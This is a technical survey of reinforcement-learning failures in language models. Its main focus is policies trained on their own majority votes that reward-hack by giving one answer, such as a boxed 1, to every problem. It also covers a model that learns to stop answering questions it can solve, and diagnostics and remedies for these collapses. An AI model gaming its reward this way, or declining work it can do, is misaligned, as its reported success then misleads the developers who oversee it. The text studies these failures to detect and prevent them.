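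## Models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Model collapse develops over several models, but a single policy can also go wrong by learning from its own output if that output determines its reward. RLVR needs a known answer for every training problem, and these become scarcer as problems get harder. Some researchers have therefore replaced the known answer with a vote among the policy's own responses. Reasoning improves at first, sometimes as much as with known answers. After longer training, the policy may give the same answer to every problem and earn a perfect reward. Researchers have called this reward hacking, performance collapse, model collapse and policy collapse.

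### The majority vote as a reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version self-rewarded training. In each step, the policy generates 32 responses to each of 16 problems. A program extracts the final answers and labels each problem with the most common one. Responses with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, whether or not the answer is right. The algorithm then updates the policy as it would with true labels, and the updated policy generates the responses for the next step.

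Suppose five responses to a problem end in 7, 7, 7, 9 and 12. The label is 7, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The algorithm, RLOO, subtracts from each reward the average of the other four. Each 7 gets an advantage of 0.5, and the 9 and the 12 each get −0.75, so training makes 7 more likely.

A vote is often more accurate than a single response because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If the right answer appears in 40% of responses and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, a vote among 32 responses almost always picks the right one, even though most of the responses are wrong. But if a wrong answer is the most common, rewarding the model for agreeing with the vote reinforces that answer.

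The reward doesn't check answers against the problem. A policy that ends every response with 1 wins every vote unanimously, so it gets the same reward as a policy that solves every problem. The reward also provides no signal to change the policy, because when all 32 responses agree, every advantage is zero.

### Early gains, then a single answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems from outside those sets. With each training set, self-rewarded training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy at its peak. With two of the sets, that peak matched the one reached by training on true answers. The third set, which shares its name with the DAPO algorithm, has 17,398 harder problems. With this set, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers, peaked at around 400 to 600 steps, and then fell.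 Each step used 16 problems, so accuracy began to fall before the policy had seen every problem once.

As accuracy fell, the self-reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 didn't prevent this. After 1,200 steps, the policy's whole response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. Its responses to other problems contained different scraps of text and the same boxed 1.

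The tokens before the answer had become close to random, so their entropy was very high, while the final answers had become almost all the same. Only the final answer counts in the vote, so the rest of the response can be anything without affecting the result.

In another case, some responses still reasoned correctly but gave the wrong final answer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using majority votes to set the reward. The model's accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, one question asked how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given strength with 100 grams of water. The response correctly calculated that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In a question about a wheel, the response derived the correct maximum speed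 and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward.

Token entropy can also fall during this failure, so it is a poor guide to whether the failure is happening. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems and found that rewarding agreement with the majority vote lowered the model's entropy faster than rewarding agreement with the true answer. The self-reward again rose while accuracy fell. These studies used different models and settings, so it is unclear why the text before the answer turned random in one case and stayed coherent in another.

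### Other rewards for confidence

He and colleagues compared majority voting with four rewards based on the policy's confidence in its own text. One is the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens gets a reward of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens gets 0.00003, so the policy learned to write very short responses. Two others reward low average uncertainty per token, and the policy lowered that average by repeating predictable text.

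Majority voting and the fourth confidence reward, self-certainty, declined most slowly. Self-certainty measures how far each next-token distribution is from an even spread over the vocabulary. But Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty collapsed in every setting they tried, including one where majority voting stayed stable. The difference may be partly because He and colleagues tuned each method separately. Tuning only delayed collapse, which still came at around 1,000 steps with the most stable settings they could find.

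### Which label fits which part

Shafayat et al. use "reward hacking" for the cause, "performance collapse" for the fall in accuracy and "model collapse" for the whole event. He et al. also use "reward hacking" and "model collapse". Rahman et al. use "reward hacking" and "policy collapse", and Ding also uses "policy collapse".

| Label | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The self-reward rises while accuracy falls | That all problems get the same answer |
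| Performance collapse | Accuracy on test problems falls | The cause |
| Policy collapse | The policy's answers no longer depend on the problem | Nothing here, but the term has several other meanings |
| Model collapse | The policy learns from its own output | There is only one model, and it learns from rewards, not by imitation |
| Entropy collapse | The final answers lose their variety | Token entropy can rise |
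| Reward collapse | Rewards stop varying once every vote is unanimous | The average reward rises |

"Reward hacking" best describes why accuracy falls. The same pattern appears when a model is over-optimised against a learned reward model, except that a reward model stays fixed until developers retrain it, while the vote changes with every update. The vote starts as a fairly good proxy, but training on it makes it a bad one. He et al. tracked how often the self-reward matched the reward based on the true answer, and found that this agreement fell along with accuracy.

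A writer can call the final state of the policy "policy collapse" if they define the term. *RAGEN-2* describes a similar failure, template collapse, in which the text can also stay varied while losing its dependence on the prompt. "Mode collapse" doesn't quite fit, because it means keeping only a few of the good responses, and here the remaining answer is wrong for most problems.

The term "model collapse" fits this failure least well. Shafayat and colleagues cite the research on recursive training but say it is an open question how far its findings apply to reinforcement learning. Ding calls the two failures related but distinct.

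### Why more problems can make training less stable

Training on more problems made the model less robust here, although more data usually has the opposite effect. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO containing 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the self-reward stopped matching whether answers were correct. Across three random seeds, every run with 512 problems collapsed and none with 32 did. They tested no size between 128 and 512, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

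They suggest that training on a small set changes the policy only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when training on 30 problems. They suggest that with so few problems, the policy's answers to each one soon all agree, and it then stops learning.

He and colleagues also analyse training on a single problem. If the KL penalty has weight $\beta$ and the policy fully optimises the reward for the current vote, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three such rounds, whether it is right or wrong. This explains how a policy becomes certain of the answer it first preferred on each problem, but not why it would answer 1 to all of them, since the analysis assumes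 that each problem's majority answer never changes.

Ding's theory, from October 2026, adds that the problems share the network's parameters. In the simplest version there are $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem $i$ are

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is common to all problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the common part. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a general preference for one number or for short answers.

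When the policy votes with three responses and answers + with probability $p$, the average push on that problem is

$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push favours whichever answer is already more common. It grows until the policy gives that answer 79% of the time, then weakens.

Suppose the model gives + a probability of 60% on half the problems and 40% on the other half. The pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel and $v$ stays where it is. If chance then moves every problem's log-odds by 0.1 towards +, the pushes become 0.058 and −0.037. Their average is positive, which moves $v$ further towards +, so the bias reinforces itself. If the probabilities start at 90% and 10% instead, the same shift gives pushes of 0.068 and −0.076. Their average is negative and moves $v$ back, so a bias shared across problems grows when the probabilities are near 50% but shrinks when they are near 0% or 100%.

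Training gradually makes every problem confident, which ends the danger. With more problems, each gets a smaller share of the updates and stays undecided for longer. The common part learns from all the problems at once, so a bias in it grows at the same rate however many there are, and it has more time to grow. Collapse begins when the number of problems exceeds roughly

$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^\star/F(a)]}.$$

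Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random bias, $a$ is the initial confidence in log-odds, and $F^\star=0.096$ is the strongest possible push.

In Ding's simulations, runs collapsed once $\lambda^2N\ln[F^\star/F(a)]$ passed about 2.6. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $a=0.5$ (a starting preference of 62 to 38), this threshold gives a critical size of about 510 problems, and the fitted value was 536. Starting at 54 to 46 lowered the critical size to 189, and starting at 75 to 25 raised it to 8,740. When the starting preference was above 79% on every problem, no answers changed. The fitted value of 536 is close to He and colleagues' 512 by coincidence, because Ding chose the value of $\lambda$ and didn't measure it in a language model.

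### The small-Transformer test

Ding tested the theory on small two-layer Transformers, which had to decide whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. Each network trained briefly on true labels and then on its own majority votes. Ordinary networks often collapsed. One of them collapsed in none of its six runs with 16 problems, but in all six with 512 or more.

A modified network processed each input twice, the second time with the input's two halves swapped, and subtracted the second output from the first. This cancelled anything that shifted all outputs equally. The network never collapsed in 168 runs, but when Ding added a strong common bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. The shared direction is therefore a cause of the collapse in these networks.

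The theory was much worse at forecasting which networks would collapse. Ding used measurements of the initial networks to predict the outcome for 154 combinations of network, settings and number of problems. The main prediction method was right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. Its average predicted probability of collapse was 46%, but 71% of runs collapsed. For one network, the theory predicted essentially no growth of a common bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

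The method did rank the risks fairly well. When a run that collapsed was compared with one that didn't, it gave the collapsed run a higher risk 87% of the time. But much of this success came from correctly rating the modified networks without an added bias as safe. One source of error is that the links between problems change during training, though this doesn't explain the misses for ordinary networks. Ding hasn't tested the theory on a pretrained language model.

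### When majority votes work

An update can still point in the right direction when many of the votes behind it are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the update from majority votes with the update from true answers, using the same responses for both, in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Once corrected for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction on every model, within the margin of error.

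This is because errors in unrelated directions mostly cancel. A hundred arrows of length 1 add up to a length of 100 if they all point the same way, but only about 10 if their directions are unrelated. The gradients from true answers have a small component in common, while the errors from wrong votes have almost none, so the common component outweighs the errors as the batch grows.

The other problems in a batch also affect the policy's output on a given problem far more than that problem's own label does. With 64 or more problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that problem. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still raised the estimated true reward on 82% of them.

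Wilson and colleagues also flipped some of the true labels on purpose. Flipping up to 30% of them at random preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it. The direction of the update therefore depends more on how much the errors have in common than on their number.

He and colleagues, who used a confidence reward, found a similar transfer between problems. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time, the policy's top answer changed between right and wrong on only three. But on six problems the most rewarded response was usually wrong, and training on any one of these corrected the policy's answers to two other problems.

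These results are compatible with Ding's theory. Once a policy leans towards the same answer on every problem, its wrong votes share a direction and no longer cancel out. Wilson and colleagues measured how closely the errors aligned at the start of training and after 10 and 20 steps. By step 20 their policy had trained on 5,120 problems, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' policy had trained on 6,400 to 9,600 when its accuracy peaked. Agreement early in training also doesn't guarantee equal results, since in Wilson and colleagues' runs, training on true answers still ended with more accurate majority answers on held-out problems.

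Whether training on majority votes helps also depends on the starting model. Rahman and colleagues found lasting gains only in models specialised in mathematics, though some others improved temporarily. Llama-3.2-3B, which had failed, improved with majority votes after they trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems didn't help.

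He and colleagues use the collapse to test the starting model. They train it on majority votes and record the step at which fewer than 1% of the self-rewards match the true ones. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach that step also gained more from ordinary RLVR, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. By their own definition, the test requires true answers to tell when the rewards have stopped matching, although they describe it as needing none.

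### Preventing the collapse

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used their true answers to find the training step at which accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled set was enough to decide when to stop.

They also tried taking all the votes from the starting model and storing them as fixed labels. A model that gives the same answer to every problem is then rewarded only on problems whose stored label matches that answer. Training was stable, and the model performed about as well as with fresh votes, so updating the labels had added risk without much benefit.

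A third method trained on only the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by how often the starting model was right or by how often its votes agreed. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and both came close to the accuracy reached by training on the whole set with true answers. This fits Ding's theory, in which problems the model is confident about suppress a common bias. But the self-reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left the policy little to learn from, and Shafayat and colleagues warn that longer training could still cause collapse.

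Cross-view rewards compare votes on different wordings of the same question. He and colleagues describe one such method, Co-Reward, in which a response earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to a paraphrase. This penalises answers that change when the question is reworded. However, a policy that answers "1" to every question still earns both points, so the method can delay the collapse but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

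An entropy bonus for varied tokens would have done little for a policy that already wrote random text before its boxed 1. Ding instead rewards variety in the answers pooled across different problems. In the Transformer test, this bonus prevented uniform answers in all 24 runs that gave it a weight of 0.5 or more, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The networks gave both answers equally often, following an arbitrary rule unrelated to the task.

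Rewarding variety among the answers to a single problem can instead stop one answer from taking over. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large the bonus for rare answers must be. For groups of $G$ responses, its weight must exceed $1/\log(G-1)$ if the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

The threshold can be calculated if the bonus is $c\log(1/f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of the group with the same answer. In a group of 16 where 15 answers agree and one differs, the differing answer gets a bonus of $2.77c$ and each of the others gets $0.06c$. The others also get the ordinary reward of 1, so the differing answer has a higher total reward only if $c$ is above 0.37. If the bonus is added after the division, the bonus must be about two to three times as large.

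In a test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples. Pass@32 rose, but the accuracy of single responses fell. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their theoretical model, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes which answer is most common, so it can't correct a wrong majority.

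## Telling the failures apart from training records

When a policy learns from its own votes, its reward rises while its accuracy falls, and its token entropy can rise or fall. Entropy can also fall during successful training, so developers have to read several records together. The table shows which way each record usually moves once a failure is under way. A ↕ means the record can move either way, and a dash means it doesn't apply.

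| Failure | What collapses | Proxy reward | Held-out quality | Token entropy | Distinct answers | Reward variance within a group | KL from the start | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-independent reward distribution | Differences in score spread between prompts | – | – | – | – | Same for all prompts | – | Stop reward-model training earlier |
| Reward drop | Reward earned in training | ↓ | ↓ | ↕ | ↕ | ↕ | ↑ | Limit the updates that precede the drop |
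| Rewards that stop varying | Training signal | ↕ | ↕ | ↕ | ↕ | ↓ | ↕ | Change the mix of prompts |
| Over-optimisation | Link between score and quality | ↑ | ↑, then ↓ | ↕ | ↕ | ↕ | ↑ | Return to the best saved policy |
| Entropy collapse | Spread of next-token probabilities | ↕ | ↕ | ↓ | ↕ | ↕ | ↑ | Raise the upper clipping limit |
| Mode collapse | Range of good responses | ↑ | ↕ | ↕ | ↓ | ↕ | ↑ | Reward variety among good responses |
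| Agreement with the policy's own votes | Dependence of answers on the problem | ↑ | ↑, then ↓ | ↕ | ↓ | ↓ | ↑ | Stop at the held-out peak |
| Model collapse | Rare data passed between models | – | ↓ | ↓ | ↓ | – | – | Keep the original data |

Token entropy is a poor way to tell the failures apart because it changes in a definite direction in only two rows of the table. KL divergence doesn't separate them well either, because any policy that learns moves away from its starting model.

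### The order of checks

1. Identify the failing object: a reward model, one policy or a series of models. To test a reward model, developers can compare the spread of its scores on very different prompts. To test a series of models, they can score every generation on the same human text. The remaining checks apply to a single policy.

2. See whether the average training reward rose or fell. A sudden, lasting fall is a reward drop. If the average is flat, count the groups in which every response earned the same reward. If there are many, a high average points to mastered problems and a low one to problems that are too hard.

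3. Compare the reward with held-out quality, measured by something other than the training reward. If quality fell while the reward rose, the likely causes are over-optimisation and, where the policy's own votes set the reward, agreement with itself. If both rose, the policy may still have lost variety.

4. Sample several responses to each of many prompts, and see whether variety fell within a prompt or across prompts.

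The third check needs a large enough test. When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions and 4.4 with 500. In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports a search agent that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions. Later tests with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%.

### Why scores for single responses miss lost variety

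Suppose ten different stories would each score 0.8. A policy that writes each of them a tenth of the time has an average score of 0.8, and so does a policy that writes the same one every time. Any measure that scores responses one at a time and averages the results can hide this difference, so developers have to compare at least two responses to the same prompt to detect it.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured such a loss in the open Olmo 3 models, using 16 responses per prompt. On creative writing, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in two fully trained versions. A judge model still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. In one version, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while a measure of varied meaning fell from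 0.54 to 0.20, so counting distinct phrases would have shown a gain in diversity.

Some variety is lost only because training removes errors. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues remeasured variety among correct responses only. 83% of the loss remained for following formatting instructions, but only 38% remained for one set of programming problems. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers even on questions the policy had not yet solved.

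The usual metrics can also miss a collapse in systems already in use. In a test reported in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of outputs collapsed. The diversity measure triggered a warning two weekly checks before accuracy showed any sign of the problem, and the change in accuracy was too small to trigger an alert. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) groups mode collapse with over-optimisation because the usual training records look healthy in both. Detecting mode collapse requires an additional measure of variety, while detecting over-optimisation requires human judgements of quality.

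Variety across prompts is a separate quantity. For example, we can compare three policies by their effective number of answers on four problems, each with a different right answer.

| Policy | Answers per problem | Answers pooled over all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 4 |
| Always answers "1" | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses evenly among the four, whatever the problem | 4 | 4 |

Developers need to count the different answers a policy gives to each problem and across all problems to see whether its answers still depend on the problem. The per-problem count can't separate a policy that is always right from one that always answers "1", because both give a single answer to each problem. The pooled count separates those two, but it can't separate the policy that is always right from one that guesses, because both give many different answers overall.

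Both kinds of variety can fall in the same model, as Karouzos and colleagues note, citing a 2024 study of RLHF by Kirk and colleagues. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also compares different models, and finds that they repeat themselves and give similar answers to one another on open-ended questions.

### A coding agent that wrote four tokens

Verma trained Qwen3-14B to fix real bugs in public software, taken from the SWE-bench benchmark. The agent ran commands in an isolated copy of the code and received a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO on about 280 bugs, with the same clipping limit in both directions and no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

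Within 30 steps, average token entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 nats and the agent's outputs shrank to about four tokens. The responses in each group became identical, the spread of rewards fell to zero, and the KL divergence jumped, but the program kept running without an error.

A single policy failed. Verma says its reward climbed and then collapsed, so under the second check this is a reward drop. A four-token response can't repair a bug, so quality fell too, which rules out over-optimisation. The responses to each prompt lost their variety, but "mode collapse" would be the wrong name because none of the remaining responses were good. The best description is an entropy collapse that ended in a reward drop and left no variation in the rewards.

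The lack of variation also helps explain how the collapse began. In a later run, only about 5% of the agent's attempts passed any test. At that rate, two thirds of groups of eight would contain no success and produce no update. Without a KL penalty or entropy bonus, only groups with mixed results could change the policy. If one attempt in eight succeeds, every token in that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, whether or not it helped. Verma also blames the symmetric clipping.

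In the second version of the run, Verma added a small KL penalty and Clip-Cov, one of the entropy remedies that Jin and colleagues compared. Entropy then held at about 0.28. Because both changes were made at once, the result doesn't show which one helped.

The sixth version stayed stable until Verma stopped it at step 146, but the agent still wasn't learning to fix bugs. Its average reward slipped from 0.196 to 0.181, even though the reward now included partial credit. Much of that credit was for activity, such as running commands, and little was for repairs. So "entropy collapse" was an accurate label for the first run, but fixing the collapse did not solve the shortage of successes. Verma next planned to train the agent to imitate a stronger model on the agent's own attempts.

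A similar loss of signal can occur with very long responses. Around the time the 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* broke down, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from and didn't activate Clip-Cov. The method that had stabilized Verma's agent could do little there.

### A model that stopped answering

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study a scoring rule meant to discourage false answers. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores $-\lambda$, and declining to answer scores 0. Answering scores higher on average than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.82 for $\lambda=4.5$.

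Suppose half of a model's questions are easy and half are hard, and it answers the easy ones correctly 90% of the time and the hard ones 20% of the time. With $\lambda=4.5$, answering earns an average of 0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one. Over all questions, the mean reward is −1.48 if the model answers everything, 0 if it answers nothing, and 0.23 if it answers only the easy ones. The last policy is best, but training can miss it because losses on hard questions make the model less likely to answer any question, including easy ones. As the model stops answering, its mean reward rises from −1.48 towards zero, so the reward curve looks like progress.

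Once the model has almost stopped, very little pulls it back. Let $p$ be the probability of answering a question, $v$ its log-odds, $v_0$ the starting log-odds and $m$ the average score from answering. The push on $v$ is

$$p(1-p)\,\big[m-\beta(v-v_0)\big].$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ scales the gradients from both the reward and the KL penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.00002 when it answers once in 50,000 attempts. The KL penalty therefore has little effect when the model has almost stopped answering, which is when it is needed. An entropy bonus weakens in the same way.

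Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions. The model's first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal, so they could read the probability of answering directly. On 500 held-out questions that the model usually got right, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the questions it usually got wrong, and the median stayed at 1.000. Training on hard questions had therefore caused the model to refuse easy ones.

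The checks, taken in order, show that a single policy failed while its reward rose. A held-out test with the same scoring rule and a similar mix of questions would also have shown improvement. To find the failure, developers must record how many questions the model answers and test its accuracy when it has to answer. The model's responses became less varied across prompts because it gave the same refusal to questions with different answers.

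Several familiar labels would suggest remedies that don't work here:

- "Over-optimisation" suggests a better reward model. But the score is the one that Che and colleagues want the deployed model to maximise, and the best policy under it would still answer the easy questions.
- "Entropy collapse" does describe the choice between answering and refusing, but the entropy bonus it suggests fades along with the reward's push.
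- "Reward collapse", in the sense of rewards that stop varying, suggests discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling more. If the model answers once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain an answer. Che and colleagues prove that discarding the other groups leaves the average push from the reward unchanged per sampled response.

GRPO can make the problem worse. If one response in a group of 16 gives an answer and the rest refuse, that response's advantage is 3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Training then favours answering whenever the model's chance of being right is above 0.5, instead of the intended 0.82.

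The proposed remedy makes the model answer every question during training and report its confidence $c$. Its reward is $2Y+1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without the term $2Y$, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports $c=0.3$ would average 0.79, less than the 1 earned by a model that is always wrong and reports $c=0$. With the term, the averages are 1.39 and 1. Developers choose the threshold for withholding answers only when they deploy the model.

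On the small model, this training raised the share of questions answered from 0.47 to about 0.8, and accuracy from 0.43 to 0.69. A separate linear probe read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can state its confidence reliably in words. Che and colleagues built the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. Without that condition, their theory doesn't predict the collapse.

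### Choosing a remedy by name

An entropy bonus is a natural response to "policy collapse" if the term means lost variety. It would be a poor choice for the runs that YSS and colleagues studied, because entropy was already rising there as the reward fell. They didn't test a bonus, but their filtering experiments suggest that it would make things worse. Their remedy of discarding updates that raise entropy wouldn't suit Verma's coding agent, because it would remove updates that could have made the policy more varied again.

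The term "reward collapse" can also mislead readers who take it in Song and colleagues' sense. They might decide to stop training the reward model earlier, but the runs by YSS and colleagues had no reward model.

A general entropy bonus can be hard to control, even when entropy is falling. Without one, the entropy of Verma's search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. A large bonus made the agent's output incoherent, and a smaller one didn't keep it stable.

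Sometimes low entropy needs no remedy. Verma stopped a mathematics run because its entropy had fallen below a preset floor, then resumed it. The run's held-out accuracy eventually reached 65.3%, up from 50.8% at an early check. When entropy alone is low, Verma now saves a copy of the policy and investigates. Verma stops the run if the spread of rewards has also collapsed and held-out quality has stopped improving.

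### What to state when reporting a collapse

A paper that reports a collapse should name the object that failed, the measure, the threshold and the time scale. YSS and colleagues give all four when they define collapse as a lasting fall in a policy's training reward to below half its value within 50 steps. Other researchers can apply the same test to their own records, even if they prefer a different threshold.

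Verma found that the average token entropy of a 14-billion-parameter policy fell by 93% in 30 steps. Che and colleagues measured a small model's probability of answering each of 500 questions that it could usually answer, and the median fell by more than 99% in ten steps. Stated this way, the results don't need the word "collapse" and couldn't be mistaken for a fault in a reward model.

Whether a policy counts as collapsed can depend on the threshold. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* recommends setting the threshold in advance and calling smaller declines "contraction". If collapse means keeping less than 80% of the effective solution modes, none of the paper's twelve trained policies collapsed, with the failed Clip-Cov run measured at its last healthy checkpoint. At a threshold of 90%, four collapsed, and at 95%, nine did.

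The time scale should include how long researchers kept observing the run after the collapse. Che and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which stopped answering by step 10 and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900 it began answering again, and its median probability of answering returned to 1.0. If the run had ended at step 5,000, the collapse would have looked permanent.
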